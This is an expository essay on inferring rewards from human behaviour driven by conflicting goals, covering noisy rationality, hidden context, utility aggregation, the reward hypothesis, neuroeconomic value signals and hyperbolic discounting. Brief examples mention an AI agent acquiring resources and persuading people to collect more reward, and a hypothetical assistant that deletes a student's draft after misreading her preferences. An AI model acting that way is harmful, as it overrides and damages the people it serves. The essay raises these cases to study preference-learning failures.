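# Inferring a reward from human behaviour that serves several conflicting goals

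## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and why several goals cause difficulty

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Machine learning researchers use it when they want a system to do a job the way people like it done, but nobody can write that down in advance. Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people will respond to changes such as a new tax. Both fields usually assume that one fixed set of preferences explains everything a person does.

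People often have goals that conflict. Someone may want both to get to work on time and to have a pleasant drive, and what she does on a given morning depends on which goal she puts first. Researchers disagree about what such behaviour shows about a person's goals, and the disagreement matters in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The travellers were trading off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

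### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a woman drives to work every morning. The *state* is whatever matters about her situation at a given moment, such as where the car is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic looks. The *actions* are what she can do in that state, such as staying on the main road or turning off towards the river. Because traffic is uncertain, the same action can lead to different new states, each with some probability. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

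A *reward function* assigns each state and action a number for how good it is for her, perhaps minus one for every minute in traffic and plus five for the stretch along the river. The *discount factor*, usually below one, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 7.29 now. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. She aims to maximise the expected discounted total of rewards. The value of a single action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted total she can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible from then on.

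Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the IRL problem formally in 2000, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the basic version, the observer knows the environment, sees an optimal policy, and has to find the reward function that makes it optimal.

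More than one reward function always fits an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's theorem that a reward function fits exactly when, in every state, the action the agent takes has at least as high a Q-value as any other action. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The all-zero reward is more of a problem, because every policy is optimal for it and so no experiment can rule it out. Other reward functions differ in substance but lead to the same behaviour in the environment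 observed, and watching the same agent in other environments can help distinguish them.

### Noisy rationality

Real drivers also make mistakes, which the basic version forbids. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the mistakes and the ambiguity together by computing a probability for every candidate reward function. If the observer has seen the driver take action a₁ in state s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on, then

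P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(sᵢ, a; R)) ]

P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function R was before any driving was observed. The fraction is the likelihood of one observed action if R were her reward. Actions with higher Q-values are exponentially more likely, and the sum in the denominator covers every action available to her. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best action. This model of her choices is called *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality.

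This model of noisy choice changes the ambiguity somewhat. The all-zero reward now implies that the driver takes every action equally often, so steady habits soon make it improbable. The scale of the reward is still ambiguous, because doubling all the rewards while halving β leaves every prediction the same. Unless somebody fixes β, the data cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weaker one that she follows more consistently.

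When there are two options and β is 1, the formula gives the difference in value between them as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that she takes the first. A difference of 0 means she takes each option half the time, a difference of 1 means she takes the better one 73% of the time, and a difference of ln 19, or about 2.94, means she takes it 95% of the time.

The same rule underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this rule is still the standard model of human choice in RLHF, and β is usually treated as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

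It is less settled what the noise represents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would need perfect estimates of every action's value, because she makes each mistake at a rate that depends on exactly how bad it is. That makes the noise an odd description of human limits, though it looks like one. Rawat and Rust set out another explanation, from economics. The person may choose her best action every time, and her choices look random only because the observer sees part of the state while she sees all of it. Economists usually model the unseen part as a random shock to the value of each option, and a suitable distribution of shocks gives the same Boltzmann formula.

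Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the agent tries to maximise total reward under a single function, R, and that her policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time or depend on what she did or saw before. The other common models also use a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three of them: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and a model in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping her choices varied. They note that all three are far simpler than the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour.

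### Where several goals come in

The case that this simplicity does damage when people have conflicting goals goes roughly as follows.

1. A person has several ends.
2. The ends sometimes conflict, so that the best option for one is a poor option for another.
3. Which end prevails varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer does not see everything that decides it.
4. The observer does see the act, but the act reflects the person's ends, her beliefs and her planner together. (The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all her mistakes and limits.)
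5. A method that allows only one reward function and random error must describe the variation as reward or as error, so some of the conflict ends up in the wrong place.

A single reward function can describe a driver who wants both a quick trip and good scenery, even when those goals conflict, as long as she always trades minutes for scenery at the same rate. The function gives each goal a fixed weight. Difficulty arises when the rate changes, which can happen between trips or during one. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, describe a driver who is trying to get to the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another, and they designed a method to sort such trips by intention. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, argue that traditional inverse reinforcement learning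 cannot capture a switch of goals within a single episode because it uses one stationary reward.

An observer who sees a driver turn off towards the river can't tell from the turn alone why she did it. She may like the river, she may have heard, wrongly, that there is an accident on the main road, or she may have been thinking about something else and missed her exit.

A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. This differs from the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, where several reward functions fit the behaviour but the true one is among them, and more observation can help identify it.

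### A commuter with two roads

Suppose the driver has two routes, a quick road and a river road. She takes the quick road 95% of the time on hurried days and 5% of the time on other days. Half her days are hurried, and the observer has only a log of which road she took.

| Days | Share on the quick road | Value of quick road minus river road |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 95% | ln 19, about +2.94 |
| Unhurried | 5% | −ln 19, about −2.94 |
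| All days pooled | 50% | ln 1 = 0 |

She has a strong preference every day, but a model with one reward and random error treats those preferences as noise and infers that she is indifferent. This is the all-zero reward again, and this time the data support it.

More data make this worse. With a flat prior, a thousand days of driving would put the inferred difference within about 0.12 of zero with 95% probability. Checking the model against the log would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that she takes the quick road half the time, and she does.

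The errors appear when somebody uses the model to make predictions. It gives her a 50% chance of taking the quick road on a hurried morning, when the right figure is 95%. If she moves to a job where only one day in five is hurried, her share on the quick road falls to 23%, but the model still predicts 50%. If instead the city puts a toll on the quick road that costs her one unit of reward, the model predicts that her use of it will drop from 50% to 27%, because it assigns the two roads equal reward before the toll. In fact she still uses the quick road on 87% of hurried days and 2% of the others, or about 45% overall, so the predicted drop is more than four times the actual one. Predicting such responses is a large part of why economists fit these models. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars to predict the effects of lower taxes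 on new cars and higher taxes on fuel.

The resulting advice is even worse. An assistant that takes her to be indifferent has no reason to treat one morning differently from another, so it might send her by the quick road every day or choose at random. Either way, it picks the wrong road on half her days, and she loses 2.94 in reward each time. When she chooses for herself, she picks the wrong road on one day in twenty (if those days are mistakes, as noisy rationality assumes), so following the assistant loses her ten times as much reward.

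Whether a wrong reward matters therefore depends on what it is used for. In both papers, Skalse and Abate say that someone who only wants to imitate a person's behaviour can accept an inferred reward that is not the person's own, as long as it helps with imitation, but someone who wants to know her preferences cannot.

The observer can account for the commuter's hurry by adding her calendar to the state. A single reward function that depends on hurry then gives the right answer on every row of the table. This works for her because something outside her head shows which goal is guiding her behaviour, and because someone recorded it.

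Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the general case, in which some *hidden context* affects people's choices and is missing from the model's input. They prove that, given unlimited data, the standard method ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. With two roads, this amounts to a majority vote among her days, in which every day counts equally because the log of her choices records how often she took each road but not how much each choice mattered. Suppose instead that she is hurried on two days in five, when the river road makes her late and is worth 10 less than the quick road, that it is worth 1 more on the other three days, and that she always chooses correctly. She takes the river road on 60% of days, so the fitted model ranks it first.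 An assistant that therefore chose the river road every day would gain her 3 and lose her 20 each working week, compared with always taking the quick road.

### Within one person and between people

That theorem does not require the hidden context to be a mood or a deadline. Siththaranjan and colleagues say it can also be the day of the week, the criterion a rater was told to apply, or the identity of the person choosing. If two neighbours shared a car, and one nearly always took the quick road while the other nearly always took the river road, their log would be identical to the commuter's.

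Still, an observer can usually tell two people apart and fit a model to each, whereas one person's actions are not labelled with the goals behind them. And when people disagree, one person's gain is another's loss. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income customers to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, which harms the students who need it. People who foresee this also have a reason to misreport what they want, to pull the model their way. When the conflict is within one person, she bears both the gain and the loss, and she can at least be asked which outcome she prefers, although it is not obvious that her answer should be final. Mathematical results about what can be recovered from mixed data therefore tend to carry over from groups to individuals, but arguments about whose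 goal should take priority carry over much less well.

A driver who is never in a hurry could also produce the 50/50 log. Every morning she finds the two roads impossible to compare but has to take one, and an observer would treat her conflict as error too. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look boundedly rational to an observer, because she may choose at random and so sometimes reverse herself.

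So the same log is consistent with a woman who doesn't care, a woman who cares a great deal in alternating directions, and a woman who is torn. Researchers have five main views of what explains such behaviour. The first is that she weighs all her goals on a single scale, and hurry is a fact about the state that changes what a minute is worth to her. The second is that her goals are consistent but she pursues them imperfectly, making systematic mistakes that a better model of her planner could describe. The third is that she consists of several agents, each with its own reward, who take turns controlling her behaviour or bargain over it. The fourth, a version of which Benavoli and colleagues hold, is that some values cannot be traded at any fixed rate, so that certain options have no ranking, or one consideration takes priority over another however large the other grows. Finally, some argue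 that nobody could determine what she wants from a log of her driving, however long, because a different reward combined with a different planner would have produced the same drives.

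## The view that all goals are weighed on one scale

In the simplest account, the commuter weighs everything she cares about on one scale and does whatever comes out ahead. Suppose the river is worth 2.94 to her every day, and being on time for an appointment is worth twice that. On a day without an appointment, the river road comes out ahead by 2.94. On a hurried day, only the quick road gets her there on time, so it comes out ahead by the same amount. This reproduces the pattern in her log even though the importance she gives each goal never changes, because what each road would get her depends on the day.

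Her goals do conflict, since on a hurried morning she can't both go by the river and be on time. But anyone with a budget has conflicts like this, and economists use a single utility function to describe a shopper who wants both bread and wine. The shopper trades one for the other at some rate. On this view, an observer who finds that rate has found the person's reward function and has nothing more to learn about her goals.

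### Why consistent choices add up to one number

The main argument for the view is a theorem about preferences over gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the theorem's four axioms using fruit and chocolate, but flats work equally well as an example.

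- Completeness: given any two flats or gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good. (Finding them equally good is a judgement. Having no view about how they compare is something else, and this axiom rules it out.)
- Transitivity: if she prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. She has the same chance of ending up with C either way, so C gives her no reason to switch.
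- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.

A person satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function*, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

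Continuity also provides a way to measure the numbers. On a scale where the worst flat scores 0 and the best scores 100, a middling flat scores 70 if she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best flat and a 30% chance of the worst. Her answer already reflects everything she cares about, such as rent, light and the neighbours, so the method produces the same kind of function whether she has one goal or twelve.

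The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that inconsistent preferences lose people money. Someone who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the flat she started with and less money. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reply that there is little evidence of inconsistent people losing wealth, health or happiness. This weakens the argument as a prediction about real people, though satisfying the axioms may still be good advice.

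### Trading rent against minutes

Suppose someone is indifferent between a flat at 900 a month with a 40-minute commute and a flat at 1,000 with a 30-minute commute. She would pay 100 a month to save ten minutes, so she values each minute at 10 a month. A third flat costs 1,100 and has a 25-minute commute. It saves five minutes more than the second, which are worth 50 to her, but costs 100 more, so she should refuse it. Adding 10 per minute of commute to the rent gives the same answer, because the total is 1,300 for each of the first two flats and 1,350 for the third.

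This assumes that every minute is worth the same. If getting below 30 minutes matters especially to her, perhaps because she could then take her child to school, she can consistently accept the flat at 1,100. But if she finds the flats at 900 and 1,000 equally good, she can't consistently prefer the flat at 1,100 to the one at 1,000 and also prefer the one at 900 to the one at 1,100. So a single trade-off predicts less than it seems to, and it takes several comparisons to show that someone is inconsistent.

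Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned this kind of reasoning into a practical method, *multi-attribute utility*, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst scores each attribute separately from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), asks the person about trade-offs, and combines the scores. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

U = k₁ u₁(rent) + k₂ u₂(commute)

Each score can be nonlinear, so cutting the commute from 30 minutes to 25 can count for more than cutting it from 40 to 35. But the formula is right only for someone who doesn't care how good and bad scores combine. She could be offered two coin tosses, one between a cheap, close flat and an expensive, distant one, and the other between a cheap, distant flat and an expensive, close one. Both give her an even chance of low rent and an even chance of a short commute, so the weighted sum is the same for each. If she dreads having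 a high rent and a long commute together, she will prefer the second toss. The formula then needs an extra term, k₃ u₁ u₂, with k₃ negative. The result is still one number, but a short commute is now worth more to her when the rent is high.

### When the weights have to be fixed

John Harsanyi proved a theorem in the 1950s that explains when a plain weighted sum is enough. He was thinking about how to combine the preferences of different people, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to one person's competing interests as well. Treat each goal as having its own preferences. Suppose that each goal's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the person's overall preferences do too, and that she is indifferent between two options whenever every one of her goals is. (Economists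 call this last condition *Pareto indifference*.) Then her overall value for any option is

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where V₁ is the option's value for her first goal, and so on, and c is a constant. Pitis points out that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy.

Because of Pareto indifference, her overall value, V, can depend only on the goals' own values. Under expected utility, the value of a coin toss between two options is, for each goal, the average of the two options' values. Her overall value for the toss must also be the average of her overall values for the two options. The same holds for gambles with other probabilities, using averages weighted by those probabilities. The only rule for combining goals that preserves these averages is a weighted sum plus a constant.

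The weights don't have to be positive. Pitis deliberately uses a weak condition so that the total can go against an objectionable preference, such as a sociopath's. Guaranteeing positive weights requires the further assumption that the person prefers one option to another whenever it is better by all her goals. The theorem also assumes that the same probabilities apply to all the goals. This is a strong assumption about a group of people, but probably a milder one about a single person, who usually has one set of beliefs. Pitis also proves that the sum may not give an ordinary reward function when the goals have different discount factors.

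The tenant who dreads high rent and a long commute together satisfies all four axioms but violates Pareto indifference. The two coin tosses are equally good for her rent goal and equally good for her commute goal, yet she prefers one of them. The theorem would apply to her if we added another goal, that of avoiding flats where everything is bad. But with enough freedom to add goals, any consistent person fits a weighted sum, so the claim that her weights are fixed is trivial unless someone lists the goals beforehand.

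### Weighted features in inverse reinforcement learning

Many IRL methods do exactly that. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng popularised the approach in 2004. The researcher chooses some features of each state, such as minutes spent, hills climbed and scenery passed, and the method infers a weight for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, so the value of a policy is

V(policy) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (expected discounted total of feature i)

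This is Harsanyi's formula with one goal per feature, so people have been using IRL to infer rewards for several conflicting goals for over twenty years.

Conflict between goals helps to show how a person weighs them. A tenant's choice between a cheaper flat and a nearer one is evidence of how she trades money for time, but her choice of a flat that is both cheaper and nearer is not. Suppose her reward falls by 0.01 for each unit of monthly rent and by 0.1 for each minute of commuting. If a flat at 1,000 has a commute five minutes longer than one at 1,100, its reward is higher by 0.5, and under noisy rationality with β = 1 she picks the more expensive flat 38% of the time. Her choices can't separate the size of the weights from β, but enough varied choices will reveal their ratio, which is 10 a month per minute.

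All of this depends on the ratio staying constant while the observer collects the choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks and for settings where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Renting a flat may be such a setting, at least if the listings are already sorted by price.

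### The reward hypothesis

Some researchers make a much bolder claim, that a single reward can capture any goal at all. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They thought several goals were no obstacle, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". (A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a list of them.)

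The hypothesis is trivially true on one reading. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if a goal is just a way of behaving, it can be expressed by a reward of +1 for every action that fits the behaviour and −1 for every other action. That reward describes what the commuter does but doesn't explain why.

Bowling and colleagues instead take a goal to be a preference between possible histories, and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, guarantee a reward of some kind, because one can define the reward for each step as the utility that step adds. But that reward might depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is needed for a Markovian reward, which depends only on the present state and action.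 It requires that adding the same experience before two possible futures multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that experience.

They also consider whether human irrationality refutes the hypothesis, and answer that having a goal is different from how one pursues it. This is a good answer for an engineer writing down a goal, but it is less help to someone doing IRL, who sees only the behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward inferred from an agent may be inadequate unless the agent's preferences are known to satisfy the axioms.

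Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a list of rewards can express more than a single reward can, but any goal that needs the list violates at least one axiom. Suppose the designer wants the fastest taxi whose safety score averages at least zero. A fast policy scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow one scores 2 and 0, so the designer prefers the slow one. Now suppose the designer can toss a coin between either policy and a crawling one that scores 0 for speed and +1 for safety. Fast-or-crawl averages 5 for speed and 0 for safety, while slow-or-crawl averages 1 and 0.5. Both are safe enough, so the designer now prefers fast-or-crawl. Mixing both policies with the same third one has reversed the designer's preference, which violates independence. Safety limits are common and sensible, so one could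 just as well conclude that independence is too strict as that the designer's goal is incoherent.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise the mathematical objection that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. For any weights that add up to one, the better of the two extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4. Someone who prefers the compromise will therefore never look like a maximiser of the sum. This is a problem for IRL with weighted features, but it doesn't by itself rule out using a single number, because multiplying the two scores gives one that favours the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a strict priority, where one goal always comes first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement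 Learning* (2024) likewise warns that accepting the hypothesis excludes goals that resist comparison.

Critics of the single-scale view object on practical grounds that an agent that keeps a separate score for each goal can adapt almost at once when the goals' importance changes, while one that has learned only from the total has to learn again. The same applies to an observer predicting what a person will do under new weights.

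Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that receives a reward for each round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The similarity is a reason to be careful about building such agents, but it is irrelevant to whether people already weigh their goals on one scale.

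### Looking for the scale in the brain

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows only that a consistent person behaves *as if* she maximised utility. The economist Milton Friedman compared such a person to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry (recounted in Hayden and Niv, 2021, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*). Neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring brain activity, have tried to find out whether the brain actually calculates utility.

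In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) concluded that a few brain areas appear to encode the values of different rewards on a common scale. Using a new meta-analysis, they identified the main one as part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. They suggested that this could one day be used to measure preferences. If so, a researcher might learn how the commuter trades scenery for time by scanning her brain instead of watching her drive.

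Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Researchers show people goods, estimate how much each person values them, and look for brain regions where the signal varies with that value. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 such studies. According to *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of goods as different as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. Sripada also reports that this activity predicts the rates at which people exchange one good for another.

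Recordings from single neurons in monkeys are more precise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. The experimenters inferred the juices' relative values from these choices and used them to interpret the neurons' firing. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of one juice on offer, some tracked the value of the chosen juice, and some tracked which juice was chosen. Electrical stimulation of the area can bias choices, which suggests that these signals contribute to them. But according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, experiments that damaged or silenced the area gave conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing the medial part of the area had no effect on choices.

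Hayden and Niv doubt that these signals are values. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Some later studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv say that most found signals that depend on the alternatives. Such a signal reflects the result of a comparison, whereas the brain is supposed to use a common currency to make the comparison. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a real scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

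They also argue that people can choose without computing overall values. A flat-hunter might pick the cheapest flat, or compare flats on each attribute and take the one that wins most often. In experiments where people choose what information to see, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, which would be odd if they were working out each option's total value. Walasek and Brown show what can happen when people choose by counting wins. Suppose three flats rank as follows, with 1 the best.

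| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose someone compares flats on location, size and rent, and prefers whichever flat is better on more of the three. Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. She then prefers flat 1 to flat 2, flat 2 to flat 3, and flat 3 to flat 1, so no utility function fits her choices.

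A learner can also do without values by learning directly which actions to take. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up always choosing one of the two best actions, and its final policy would then not show that 2 drops are better than 1. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned about one pair of options that sometimes gave rewards and another pair that sometimes gave punishments. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair, they tended to choose the one from the punishment pair. They seem to have learned that it was the right choice in its own pair, rather than how much it was worth.

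Sripada replies that a learner like this still uses a total reward to decide which actions to strengthen, so the common currency operates during learning even if not at the moment of choice. Similarly, people seem to choose between rules of thumb according to how well each has worked and how much effort it takes. Sripada concedes that someone following a rule of thumb does not choose directly by the options' values. This is a large concession for IRL, because the observer sees only the final choices.

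### Whether a value signal would mean stable weights

Even if the brain computes one value for every option, the weights behind that value could vary. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may well represent a common currency, but that the exchange rate between that currency and a person's drives changes with context. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes a clear case in which orbitofrontal neurons respond to an odour that signals a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

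Defenders of fixed weights can say that thirst is part of the state, just like the commuter's hurry. That seems right for thirst, which an experimenter can control, but it can't explain every shift. As Hayden and Niv note, if value can depend on whatever has just happened, it adds nothing to an explanation based on recent events alone. Brain scans don't solve this problem, since researchers identify value signals by how well they match choices. If a signal stopped matching choices, nobody would know which of the two reflected value. The absence of a signal wouldn't refute fixed weights either, because the tenant could stick to 10 a month per minute out of habit and a weighted sum would still describe her choices perfectly.

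The better test is whether people's trade-offs stay the same when only the list of options changes, and often they don't. In one of Sripada's examples, job candidate A has a good personality and a weak work ethic, candidate B has the reverse, and people like them about equally. When a third candidate, S, who is very similar to A, joins the list, B's share of the choices hardly changes, while A's falls by roughly half. Walasek and Brown take such effects as evidence against a common currency, because a common currency would fix the trade-off between attributes. Sripada agrees that the effects are decisive against standard expected utility theory, but thinks the brain could still use a common currency. In the model Sripada favours, attention moves at random between personality and work ethic. People choose B when their attention is on work ethic, and split their choices between A and S when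 it is on personality.

In that model, the importance of each attribute could be stable, but an observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that it changes. Under noisy rationality, the odds of choosing A over B can't depend on the other candidates. When A and B are the only candidates and each is chosen half the time, the observer infers that they are equally good. When S is added and the shares are 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for S, the observer infers that B is better than A by ln 2, or about 0.69. To keep one fixed set of weights, the observer has to stop assuming that people turn their weights into choices in a noisily rational way.

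## The view that people have consistent goals but pursue them imperfectly

One alternative to assuming noisy rationality is to assume that people's goals are more consistent than their behaviour suggests, and that much of what looks like conflict is error. A person may plan only a step or two ahead, believe something false, or give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Such errors repeatedly push her in the same direction, so they don't average out as random noise does. On this view, an observer should include the errors in a model of how she plans, then infer the single reward function behind her behaviour.

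*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who heads for an orange star rather than a blue one. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, she heads for the blue one. She may have preferred the orange star all along and failed to see how to reach it. But an observer who rules out mistakes has to suppose that her goals changed, because no single reward function makes all of her paths optimal.

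### How impatience reverses a choice

Some people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A constant daily discount factor can't explain this. The $110 always comes one day after the $100, so the choice would depend only on whether 100 is more than 110 times the discount factor, however far off the payments are.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain it. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures her impatience, instead of multiplying it by the same factor for each day of delay. With k = 1, the two payments are worth the following to her.

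| When she chooses | $100 | $110 one day later |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the first payment | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| 9 days before | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| 30 days before | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

She plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes her mind when the smaller one is less than nine days away. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), extensive research suggests that this rule fits people and other animals better than a constant discount factor does. The paper also restates a result from the 1950s that only a constant factor guarantees that preferences never reverse as time passes.

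Her behaviour also depends on whether she expects the reversal. Economists call her *naive* if she expects to keep valuing things as she does now, and *sophisticated* if she correctly predicts what she will do later and plans around it.

### A task with nine days to do it

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans use a procrastinator called Alice to show what goes wrong when an observer ignores this. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing brings her a later reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She waits until the ninth day to do it. The observer knows the −1 and has to infer R.

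Steinhardt and Evans compare two models that both allow for random error of unknown size. One assumes Alice is otherwise optimal, while the other allows that she may discount hyperbolically, by an unknown amount.

After six days of waiting, the model that assumes optimality puts nearly all its probability on R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice doesn't think the task is worth doing. If R were more than 1, working today would always be slightly better than waiting. A noisily rational Alice would then have a less than 1 in 2 chance of waiting each day, and a less than 1 in 64 chance of waiting six days in a row. If R were less than 1 and she rarely made mistakes, she would wait nearly every day, which fits the evidence far better.

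Then Alice does the task, which someone who didn't care would hardly ever do. Under this model, the only remaining explanation is that she has been choosing almost at random throughout. Random choices carry no information about R, so by day nine the observer's estimate, which was badly wrong on day six, has gone back to roughly what it was before the first day.

The model that allows hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. Suppose k = 1, R is 2.6 and arrives the day after she works, and the penalty for delay is negligible. Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37. So she puts the task off, intending to do it tomorrow, and the next day she faces the same choice. On day nine, her last chance, she works because 0.30 is better than nothing.

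This Alice is naive. A sophisticated Alice with the same R and impatience works on day three. She foresees that if she didn't work that day, she wouldn't start until day six, and on day three she values starting then at only 0.27.

Allowing for the wrong bias can be just as misleading as allowing for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that draws this conclusion and deletes her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

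### Inferring the error together with the reward

An observer who doesn't know which error a person is making can infer it along with her goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a possible person by what she values, what she believes, how noisy her choices are, whether she discounts the future and, if she does, how steeply and whether she is naive or sophisticated. They use Bayes' rule, as in the formula for noisy rationality, to find the probability of each combination given what she does.

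The test case is a diner walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode she takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever she wants, since the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started. But her route makes sense if she is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee being tempted. She must value the café more than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

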